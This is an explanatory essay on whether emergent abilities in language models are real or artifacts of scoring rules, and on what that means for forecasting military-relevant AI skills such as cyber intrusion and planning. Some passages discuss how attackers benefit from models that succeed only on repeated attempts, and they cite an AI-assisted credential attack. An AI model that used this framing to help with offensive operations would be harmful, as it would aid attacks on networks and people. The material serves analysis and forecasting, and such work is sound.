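# Emergent abilities, metric artifacts and the forecasting of military-relevant AI skills

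## What the dispute is about and which skills it concerns

An emergent ability of a large language model is a skill that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that could not have been predicted by extending the trend in the smaller models' results. The term came into wide use in 2022, when researchers at Google, Anthropic and elsewhere pointed to tests on which successively larger models scored near zero, or no better than guessing, until scores rose sharply at some larger size. A year later, critics argued that many of these jumps are metric artifacts, meaning that the scoring method produces the jump while the underlying behaviour improves steadily. The dispute continues, and it matters to defence analysts because they have to judge now what AI systems will be able to do in two or three years, and the easiest way to do that is to extend the trend in past results.

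### Loss and scaling laws

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common scheme splits "highest" into "high" and "est" (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*). During training, the model goes through a huge body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability $p$ to the token that actually followed, its loss at that position is $-\ln p$. This is zero when the model was certain of that token, 0.69 when it gave a probability of one half, and 2.3 when it gave one in ten. A model's overall loss is the average across positions, usually in text that the developers kept out of training.

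Developers lower the loss by adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model, $N$) and training tokens ($D$), both of which require more arithmetic. Researchers call the total amount of arithmetic the training compute, $C$, and count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A good approximation is $C \approx 6ND$, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to correct the parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 3×10²³ FLOP.

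What does the extra arithmetic buy? Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that, as long as data and compute did not run short, the loss followed a power law:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}, \qquad \alpha_N \approx 0.076$$

The constant $N_c$ depends on how the text was cut into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent is more informative because it determines how fast the loss falls as the model grows. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95. Data and compute have laws of the same form, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050, so using ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. These gains are small but very regular, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

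A later version of the formula, from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model, handles parameters and data together and adds a floor:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, since nobody can predict text with certainty. Van Duijn and colleagues give the fitted values as $E \approx 1.69$, $A \approx 406$, $B \approx 411$, $\alpha \approx 0.34$ and $\beta \approx 0.28$. With these values, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. It predicts about 1.94 for Chinchilla, which was trained with a similar amount of compute but has 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. A developer can calculate this loss before paying for the training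 run, which is a large part of why companies have been willing to pay.

Neither formula has a term for arithmetic, translation or computer intrusion. Loss is an average over everything in the text, and any one skill affects only a small part of it. A model's loss can therefore fall as predicted while a specific skill appears unexpectedly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to weather forecasting, where a season's average is easier to predict than a particular day.

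### The examples of 2022

The most widely used definition comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which counts an ability as emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do. In their description, test performance stays near the level of random guessing as training compute increases, until some critical scale, then climbs well above it. Wei, Tay and colleagues catalogued 137 such abilities, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025).

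Arithmetic is the best-known case. Ganguli and colleagues report that every version of OpenAI's GPT-3 below 6 billion parameters got fewer than one in a hundred three-digit additions right. The 13-billion version, trained with about 2×10²² FLOP, got 8 per cent right, and the 175-billion version 80 per cent. Wei and colleagues place the emergence of this skill at 13 billion parameters, where the score first rises above its near-zero level, and the emergence of four- and five-digit addition at 175 billion. On a benchmark that mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, Google's LaMDA models began to improve sharply only at about 10²³ FLOP, some five times the compute that GPT-3 had needed. The GPT-3 family had no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the steepest part of its three-digit addition curve is based on only two models, one about thirteen times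 the size of the other.

The second example, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), is a much broader test. It consists of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, including history, law and mathematics, and guessing earns 25 per cent. Models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing. At 3 to 5×10²³ FLOP, GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla all scored well above chance. Gopher's versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters stayed under 30 per cent, while the full model reached 60 per cent. This result does not quite fit the comparison to the weather, because an average over 57 subjects should behave more like a season than a day. Perhaps the subjects all require some common skill, such as handling the multiple-choice format, and a model that acquires it improves on every exam at once.

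Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is the most instructive of the three for a forecaster. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at full size, and neither did Chinchilla at about 5×10²³ FLOP. GPT-3's developers, who knew the model best, suspected that it failed because it reads text in one direction only, and they proposed training a model of comparable size that reads in both. Their explanation was sensible, but more scale turned out to be enough. Google's later model PaLM, which also reads in one direction, scored above chance at 540 billion parameters and about 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP.

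Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in prompting and fine-tuning techniques. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before answering, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. A laboratory that tried either method on a small model might well have dropped it.

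The scale at which an ability first appears depends as much on the training methods of the day as on the ability itself. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, had not, possibly because Google trained it on better data. Instruction following at first seemed to require 68 billion parameters, but it soon worked in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

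Current models do three-digit sums, MMLU and Word in Context with ease. Berti and colleagues cite scores of 96.4 per cent on grade-school mathematics problems for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 87.7 per cent on doctoral-level science questions for OpenAI's o3, which is higher than human experts score. The old examples are still useful because they show what a careful person would have predicted at the time and how far off that prediction would have been.

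### Abruptness, predictability and use

The word "emergent" covers several claims, and one can be true without the others. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), which set out the metric-artifact argument, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo drew two properties from earlier work: sharpness, meaning that the ability seems to go from absent to present almost at once, and unpredictability, meaning that nobody could have predicted the scale at which this happens. An analyst also needs to ask whether the change affects what a person can do with the model.

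Whether a change looks abrupt depends on how one plots it. Schaeffer and colleagues trace most reported jumps to scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. The horizontal axis also matters because it is usually logarithmic, so a thirteenfold increase in model size takes up little room.

Predictability concerns what someone could have known beforehand, so a steep curve may still be predictable. Wei and colleagues reasoned that extrapolating from small models' results cannot reveal an ability those models lack. This is true of the simplest forecast, which extends a series of zeros with another zero, but it leaves open whether some other measurement would have given warning. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving smoothly while the scores stayed flat, but they could not use the loss to predict the scale at which the scores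 would move. Much of the dispute goes wrong because one side treats a smooth curve as proof that the jump was foreseeable, while the other treats the jump as proof that it was not.

The practical importance of a jump in ability depends on the job and on what other means are available for doing it. An accountant can't use a sum that has only most of its digits right, even if the share of correct digits has been rising smoothly. But GPT-3's jump in addition made no difference to anyone's work, because computers could already add.

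Some researchers want to reserve the word "emergent" for a stricter idea. Berti and colleagues side with Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who hold that researchers cannot determine whether an ability is emergent from a performance curve, steep or smooth, and must instead find a compact mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour. This may be the better scientific concept, but it is of limited help to an analyst who wants to know what a rival's model will be able to do and cannot inspect it.

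### Cyber, planning and research skills in defence

Armed forces want cyber skills to break into an adversary's networks and to protect their own, which includes searching source code for vulnerabilities and traffic for signs of an intruder. Planning skills help a headquarters staff digest information, compare courses of action and write operational plans. Research skills reduce the time it takes to turn a finding, such as how an enemy system works, into a weapon or a countermeasure.

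The US military is already funding AI for such work and organising around it. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reports that US Cyber Command asked for 5 million dollars for "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2026 and 138 million in fiscal 2027. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that an Army task force has mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of AI agents. For planning, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has backed Thunderforge, a system that combines language models with simulations and wargames (DefenseScoop, 2025). The US Department of War's January 2026 press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, announced Agent Network, a project to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution",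 and Open Arsenal, a project aimed at "turning intel into weapons in hours, not years". The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office lists both among its projects. These budgets and announcements show demand for AI, but they are weak evidence of how well the models do the work.

### Why a forecaster needs an answer

If models have so far done one of these jobs badly, that can reassure an analyst only if later performance follows from earlier performance. In that case, a poor record means there is time, and the analyst can estimate how much. Otherwise, it predicts about as little as GPT-3's results on Word in Context did in 2020. Ganguli and colleagues warned early that, although their own examples were harmless, harmful abilities could appear at scale in the same way, with no sign of them in smaller models. Expecting a leap at any moment is also a mistake. An analyst who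 does so has no basis for preferring one year's budget to another's and will eventually be ignored.

A jump in ability might arise at several points between training and use, and it matters which one. Training predictably lowers the average loss. At any single position, a lower loss means a higher probability for the correct token, since $p = e^{-L}$, but the tokens that matter for one skill need not improve in step with the average. A scoring rule then converts token probabilities into a test result, and may hide progress until the model gets whole answers right. Real work takes many steps, so a small gain in reliability at each step can let a model complete much longer jobs. In a cyberattack, success also depends on the target. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment by the US Congress's audit office, describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services to run a widespread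 campaign in February 2026. The attacker used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices whose owners had not turned on multi-factor authentication.

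## How a scoring rule can make steady improvement look like a jump

Under a scoring rule called exact match, a model that writes out a five-digit sum earns one point if every digit is right and nothing otherwise. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole sum right about 3 per cent of the time, and one that gets each digit right 90 per cent of the time will get the whole sum right about 59 per cent of the time. The score rises about nineteenfold even though the chance of getting each digit right nearly doubles. Schaeffer and colleagues based their case against emergent abilities on this effect.

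### From loss to exact match

Their derivation starts with the kind of power law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to loss. Suppose that a model's loss on the tokens of a correct answer falls as its number of parameters $N$ grows:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The chance of getting one token right is then

$$p(N) = e^{-L(N)}$$

which climbs smoothly towards 1. If the answer is $k$ tokens long and the grader wants all of them, the chance of full marks is roughly

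$$p(N)^k = e^{-k\,L(N)} = \exp\!\left[-k\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

Nothing in these formulas jumps. Here is what the last step does to answers of 5 and 20 tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Average number of wrong tokens in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3% | about 0% | 10 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 17% | 0.1% | 6 |
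| 0.80 | 0.22 | 33% | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 59% | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 82% | 0.2 |

For the 20-token answer, the model makes most of its progress on individual tokens before its score rises much above zero. Reducing the number of wrong tokens from 10 to 4 raises the score by one point out of 100, while eliminating nearly all of the last 4 raises it by another 81.

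The formula assumes that every token is equally hard and that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that neither is true. If errors cluster, say because a model either carries digits correctly throughout a sum or doesn't, exact match will be closer to $p$ than to $p^k$ and the distortion will be smaller. Some parts of an answer may also improve more slowly than others. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that the hardest step then comes to limit accuracy on the whole answer, which improves more slowly than the simple formula predicts.

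The steepness of the rise depends on $\alpha$. On the usual logarithmic axis, a longer answer shifts the curve towards larger models without changing its shape, because raising $k$ has the same effect as raising $N_c$. The exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found for text in general, 0.076, is much too small to produce a jump. With that exponent, the formula would have taken GPT-3's score on three-digit addition from 8 per cent at 13 billion parameters to about 13 per cent at 175 billion, but the actual score at 175 billion was 80 per cent. Matching that rise requires an exponent of about 0.93, twelve times as large. With the larger exponent, the formula gives a 6-billion-parameter model a score of roughly half a per cent, which agrees with the reported scores of under 1 per cent.

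A smooth curve fits GPT-3's addition results well enough. Schaeffer and colleagues offer the power law only as an illustration, so their argument doesn't require its exponent to match the general one. But the scoring rule explains only the flat stretch at the start, not why arithmetic improved so much faster than text prediction as a whole, which a forecaster in 2020 would have needed to know.

### The gains that a small test misses

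A test's resolution, the smallest success rate above zero that it can record, is about one divided by the number of questions, or 1 per cent for a 100-question test. A model that gets each token right 70 per cent of the time has a true success rate of 0.08 per cent on 20-token answers, so it has a 92 per cent chance of failing every question on that test. Even at 80 per cent per token, it has a 31 per cent chance of scoring zero.

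The improvement from 0.5 to 0.7 per token multiplies the true success rate by more than 800, but an evaluator using a small test will most likely record zero both times. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, the evaluator would need about 3,750 questions at the higher success rate and some 3 million at the lower. Repeated scores of zero on a small test are therefore compatible with very rapid progress as well as with none.

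*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) finds a similar problem in methods that improve an AI agent by accumulating small revisions. It reports that the typical differences between methods are too small for current tests to identify, and that some of the large gains came from the grading. Adding a single sentence could reproduce these gains, typically by adapting the agent's answers to a grader that accepted only one format. When the researchers graded the answers by meaning, the gain disappeared.

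### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

If exact match and small tests produce the jump, a less strict score or a bigger test should remove it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried both on the four GPT-3 models that outsiders could use in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After seeing two worked examples, the models added pairs of four-digit numbers and multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers. Under exact match, the jump appeared for answers of four or five digits.

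The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn an answer into the correct one. In their model, this distance is about $k(1-p)$, so it falls in proportion to the error rate per token, as in the last column of the table. Scored this way, the models improved steadily with size. For the other remedy, the researchers kept exact match and generated more test questions. All four models now scored above chance, and their success rates fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as $p^k$ predicts.

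The larger test is more convincing because it keeps the original scoring rule. Edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the right answer is 5000 and each digit is a token, 4999 is wrong in four places and 9000 in only one, even though 4999 is much closer. There are also just four models, and the largest is 26 times the size of the next. Most of the rise took place in that gap, and we can't learn much about the shape of the curve there from either result.

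### Multiple choice

Scores on multiple-choice tests can jump too, and long answers can't be the reason, because the model only has to pick an option. The usual rule gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. Suppose a question has two options, and successively larger models give the right one a probability of 0.40, 0.45, 0.49 and 0.51. They score 0, 0, 0 and 1.

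Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which an underlying quantity improves gradually but the test records only whether it has passed a threshold. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps a little higher with each month of training, but the share of successful attempts goes from almost none to almost all within a short period.

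That explains a jump on one question, but the score for a whole test jumps only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size. If they cross at different sizes, the average climbs gradually. The mix of questions can also hide progress. As Zhao points out, if models get worse at the easy questions and better at the hard ones, the total can stay flat for a while and then rise.

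For multiple-choice tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the usual rule with the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. For a question with two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the right answer, so lower is better. The four models above would get 0.36, 0.30, 0.26 and 0.24. The researchers applied it to Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were available, on tasks where those models had shown a jump under the usual rule, and the jumps disappeared.

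An appendix to the 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues gives a reason to be careful with this result. They looked at the probabilities that LaMDA models gave to right and wrong options on three multiple-choice tasks, one of which had only 32 questions. As the models grew, the loss fell for both the right and wrong options, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. The two losses diverged only at a certain size, where the scores also rose.

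A model's Brier score can improve just because its probabilities become less extreme. Suppose a model guesses at random between two options, giving the right one a probability of 0.95 half the time and 0.05 the other half. Its average Brier score is 0.45, where lower is better. A model that always gives both options 0.5 scores 0.25. It is better calibrated but no better at telling the right answer from the wrong one. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement may have been of this kind, in which case a forecaster who extrapolated it would have been partly projecting calibration rather than skill. Tracking the gap between the probabilities of right and wrong answers is safer, though *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports abrupt switches even in that gap, and a 2024 paper by Schaeffer and other colleagues discusses how hard it is to predict the probabilities of wrong answers.

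### How many of the reported jumps this explains

Most of the models behind the 2022 examples were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues could not rescore them. They instead surveyed published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks scored by 39 preferred metrics. They first calculated a statistic that compares a model family's overall improvement with the typical step between neighbouring sizes, and is high when one step accounts for most of the rise. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed any sign of a jump. The emergent abilities that Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, had labelled by hand were similarly concentrated. They appeared under 4 metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92 per cent of them.

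If jumps reflected only a change in the models, one would expect them under all sorts of metrics, so their concentration under two scoring rules is good evidence that scoring matters. The 92 per cent figure is weaker evidence if those two rules also produced a large share of all BIG-Bench results, and the survey does not correct for how often researchers used each rule. Scoring the same outputs in two ways, as with GPT-3 and LaMDA, avoids that problem. The survey raises another worry about the original claims. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, there are close to 90,000 combinations, and some will show a jump by chance.

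In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create abrupt new abilities in image models, where researchers had not reported any, by changing the score. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, an ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters and digits by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly. These results show that a scoring rule can produce a jump by itself, but not that the rule was responsible in any particular language task.

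Public accounts of this work went beyond the evidence. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." The House Science Committee wrote that the 2022 findings had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis", according to an explainer on emergent abilities from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The paper says only that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and that language models may still have real emergent abilities. This narrower claim has held up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all.

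### From a smooth measure to a forecast

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism in their 2022 paper, which warns that scoring long answers by exact match may make many small gains look like emergence. They doubted that this was the whole explanation, because jumps also occurred on many classification tasks, which don't require long answers, and because a strict score for the final answer does not explain why the intermediate steps suddenly improved too. In an appendix, they observed that the loss on three tasks with written answers had an "elbow" at the model size where the scores began to rise sharply. They also tried three metrics that give partial credit for text, BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, and saw the same jumps.

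Schaeffer and colleagues have a good reply on BLEU and ROUGE. BLEU multiplies together the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences, so a zero for any length makes the whole score zero. The sentence "hello there general" gets a BLEU score of 0 against an identical reference because it contains no four-word sequence. In their simulations, both BLEU and ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly. The simulations did not cover BLEURT, which uses a trained model to rate the text.

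A more basic objection is that a smooth measure is of little use until someone can turn it into a forecast of the score that matters. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post replying to the critics, Jason Wei wrote that finding a measure that could predict exact match or multiple-choice scores would be very significant, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of one. He said a successful attempt would measure loss and accuracy in several small models, predict the loss of a large one, and convert that loss into accuracy. He also noted that in one task, transcribing words from the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself had a large kink.

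Schaeffer and colleagues chose edit distance and the Brier score for these tasks after researchers had found the jumps. In a discussion of their paper on the forum LessWrong, one critic accepted that you can always find a smoother measure in hindsight, but asked which one a forecaster should have picked beforehand. Another participant replied that nobody needs hindsight to think of partial credit. Both have a point, because edit distance is an obvious choice for sums but would be a bad one for computer programs, where two correct answers may have hardly a line in common.

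Later in 2023, Hu and colleagues agreed with Schaeffer and colleagues about resolution but kept the original metric, because a smooth substitute gives too little information about the result that people want. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt the same problem until it succeeds once or twice, with a limit of around 100,000 attempts. The number of successes divided by the number of attempts estimates the true success rate, however small.

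With this method they could measure success rates of around one in 100,000 in small models, and the rates rose steadily with size. The formula for exact match makes a prediction about how they should rise. If $s$ is the success rate, taking logarithms twice gives

$$\ln(-\ln s) = \ln k + \alpha \ln N_c - \alpha \ln N$$

so a plot of the left-hand side against $\ln N$ should be a straight line. On three tests it nearly was, including one on guessing films from emoji that researchers often cite as an emergent ability. Hu and colleagues fitted the relationship to models with between 30 million and 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model before training it.

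Their best-known result is for HumanEval, a set of programming problems in which the model's code has to pass tests. They predicted a success rate of 5.987 per cent, and the model achieved 5.990. They forecast each problem separately. For problems that were too hard for the small models, they used the loss on a reference solution to supply the missing data, much as Jason Wei had proposed. With models trained on a different mixture of data, they predicted 4.40 per cent and the result was 4.28. A simpler fit to the average of all the problems was too high by 9 per cent of the actual score in the first case and 21 per cent in the second.

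These are real forecasts of an all-or-nothing score, and the method is public. As Hu and colleagues note, OpenAI had already reported that it could predict GPT-4's performance on tasks using less than a ten-thousandth of the compute, but it did not disclose how, and it acknowledged that it still could not predict some abilities. The published forecasts extrapolate much less far, to a model only 1.6 times the size of the largest one in the fit, and that model still failed about 19 problems in 20. Predicting a 6 per cent success rate from slightly smaller models is much easier than predicting 80 per cent from models that are near zero. PassUntil doesn't yet work for multiple choice, because the success rate from random guessing hides the small gains. On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, success rose faster than the straight line predicts.

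### When only full success counts

Jason Wei remarks that a model asked for 15 + 23 should say 38, and that although 37 may be closer than −2.591, giving it partial credit seems unhelpful. The argument is stronger for an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner did not intend. An exploit with one wrong memory address gives the attacker no access and may crash the target and alert its defenders. The CSET explainer, which gives autonomous hacking as its example of a dangerous ability, says that a model that can almost do a task is not much more useful than one that can't do it at all.

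This argument is right for judging whether a model is dangerous today, and an evaluator doing that should count working exploits. It is much weaker for forecasting, because an analyst can use a near miss to estimate how far off success is, even if the near miss is useless to an attacker. Similarly, an athlete who knocks the bar off at 98 centimetres is more likely to clear it next month than one who knocks it off at 60.

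A model that rarely completes a task correctly can still be useful to an attacker who can try again. A model that gets each of 20 tokens right 80 per cent of the time produces a correct answer about once in 87 attempts, so a 100-question test has nearly a one-in-three chance of recording no successes. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them give a 69 per cent chance of at least one success, and an attacker who can rehearse on a private copy of the target software will know which one worked. Such an attacker could benefit from a model that an evaluator had scored at zero. For an operation that allows only one attempt, the same model would be of little use, and even the 82 per cent in the bottom row of the table might not be good enough. The success rate at which a model becomes useful therefore depends on the consequences of failure, which no scoring rule can measure.

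Repeated sampling suits exploits better than the other remedies do, because a computer can run each attempt and check the result. Edit distance suits them poorly, since one wrong character can ruin an exploit and two that work may look nothing alike. Many other tasks cannot be checked automatically. Barak notes that real tasks often require a model to get a whole series of steps right, and that nobody may know how to divide the task into predictable parts before it has been solved. Slides for a Stanford University reading group (2026) raise a related doubt about whether many of the abilities people care about are smooth functions of token probabilities at all. The CSET explainer illustrates the difficulty with a RAND Corporation experiment in which teams with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for a biological attack. Nobody could repeat such an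 exercise 100,000 times, and it is not obvious how to measure how close a bad plan was to a good one.

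## Jumps that remain when the scoring rule is changed

Some jumps remain when the scoring rule is changed. In a few cases the loss itself stays flat and then drops, so giving partial credit for answers would not have provided a warning. Training the same small model hundreds of times also shows that whether a given run acquires a skill can depend partly on chance.

### A threshold in the loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots test scores against a model's training loss instead of its size. Models trained with similar compute can reach different losses, as Gopher and Chinchilla did, and loss is the better guide to how much a model has learned. The researchers trained 31 models on one mixture of English and Chinese text. Three of them, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion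 tokens and tested about every 43 billion tokens. The other 28 had at most 6 billion parameters and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens.

On each of 12 tests, models of different sizes scored about the same at the same loss. Scores on eight of the tests improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On these, all three large models scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The 28 smaller models stayed close to guessing on all four, so an analyst who had only those models would have seen no upward trend to extrapolate.

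Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability that the models assigned to the correct option stayed flat down to the same threshold. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but only towards 0.75, which is the score for uniform guessing when the squared errors on all four options are added up, as they were here. That early improvement was in calibration, and some of LaMDA's improvement may have been too. Du and colleagues suspect that only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform guessing on the tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored, though this depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the Brier score.

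They didn't rescore GSM8K, where a model has to write out several steps and gets credit only for the right final answer. That all-or-nothing rule could account for much of the flat stretch in GSM8K scores, so the case for a real threshold depends mainly on the two sets of exams.

Du and colleagues propose to define an emergent ability by loss. If $\eta$ is the threshold, the score above chance is zero while $L \geq \eta$ and some rising function of the improvement after that. Combining this with a scaling law that has a floor, $L(N) = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, gives the smallest model that will show the ability for a fixed amount of data:

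$$N^{*} = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

A developer can calculate everything on the right-hand side in advance except $\eta$, which becomes known only when some model crosses it. A rough guess at $\eta$ isn't much help, because with the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34, a threshold half as far above the floor requires a model nearly eight times as large. The loss also depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so outsiders can't apply a value of 2.2 from one company's models to another's.

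### How much of the MMLU jump is the answer format

MMLU tests both a model's knowledge and its ability to pick the letter that stands for the right answer. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, separated the two using 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. With the usual multiple-choice questions, the sharp rise remained under the Brier score, which agrees with Du and colleagues. They then removed the list of options from the prompt and checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. With this method, called cloze scoring, accuracy rose much more smoothly with compute.

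The older models in the group were also given practice at multiple choice, using questions from other tests. Without practice, MMLU scores began to rise at about 1.3×10²² FLOP of training compute. After 6,400 practice questions the rise began at 5.6×10²¹, and after 64,000 at 5.6×10²⁰, some 23 times lower than without practice. A straight line on a logarithmic compute axis explained 63 per cent of the variation in scores before practice and 95 per cent after it.

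Much of the MMLU jump therefore comes from learning to handle the format. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, describes a model that began to learn the format only after about 400 billion training tokens. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) compared easier and harder ways of testing the same skill and found that demands of this kind lower weaker models' scores the most. For example, a small model may give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one but still fail when asked which is correct.

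The format can't fully explain the jumps, though. Du and colleagues also used RACE, a reading test with multiple-choice questions much like those of MMLU, and scores on it improved from the start. They attribute the difference to difficulty, since RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer. Learning a format also doesn't reveal everything a model knows. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through the training of two models, asking about each in six formats. When a model already knew a fact in one format and could handle a second format for other facts, the fact failed to show up in the second format when it should have in about half of cases (47.9 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 50.3 per cent for the 32-billion one).

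A defence analyst can't safely rule out a skill that a model can learn from 64,000 practice questions. The fine-tuning costs very little compared with the original training, and a rival who wants the skill will pay for it.

### Training the same model hundreds of times

Each point on a scaling curve usually comes from one training run. Training involves chance, because the initial parameter values and the order of the text depend on a random seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues studied what happens when training is repeated with many different seeds and everything else stays the same.

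Zhao and colleagues' main task was addition. They trained 200 small models at each of several sizes on sums with numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. The models wrote their answers backwards and received hints about each digit's position, which earlier researchers had found makes longer sums possible. A model can succeed at 40 digits only if it has learned a procedure that works beyond the lengths it practised. The researchers varied the models' depth, from 1 layer to 12, and separately their width, measured in attention heads per layer. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens to draw on when the model processes the current one.

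At many sizes the results were bimodal, with some runs doing well on the longer sums, others doing badly, and few in between. To check whether exact match was responsible, the researchers replaced it with the highest token loss in each answer, averaged over the test. They used the highest loss because one wrong digit ruins a sum, and an average over 40 digits would hide it. The new measure has no cutoff, but the runs still split into two groups.

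Their explanation of sudden jumps has four steps.

1. Very small models fail whatever the seed. On a second task, counting, one-layer models were nearly perfect at the lengths they had practised and failed at longer ones, however wide the researchers made them.
2. At some size, a few runs begin to succeed. In the addition experiments this happened at 3 layers, or at 2 heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues call this the minimum capacity for the skill. The change is abrupt, because the successful runs form a separate group straight away instead of pulling gradually ahead of the rest.
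3. As models get larger still, the share of runs that succeed rises gradually, and so does the average score of the successful ones.
4. Once successes outnumber failures, the most common result switches from a low score to a high one. Someone who trains one model at each size will probably see a jump somewhere around there, well above the minimum capacity.

If $q$ is the share of runs that succeed at a given size, and $s$ and $f$ are the average scores of successful and failed runs, the average over all runs is

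$$\bar{A}(N) = q(N)\,s(N) + \big(1 - q(N)\big)\,f(N)$$

All the quantities on the right can change smoothly while any single run scores close to either $s$ or $f$. In the following invented example, successful runs score 80 per cent and failed ones zero:

| Relative model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common result | Chance that a developer training one model per size first succeeds here |
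|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% | Failure | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 16% | Failure | 19% |
| 4 | 45% | 36% | Failure | 34% |
| 8 | 70% | 56% | Success | 29% |
| 16 | 90% | 72% | Success | 11% |

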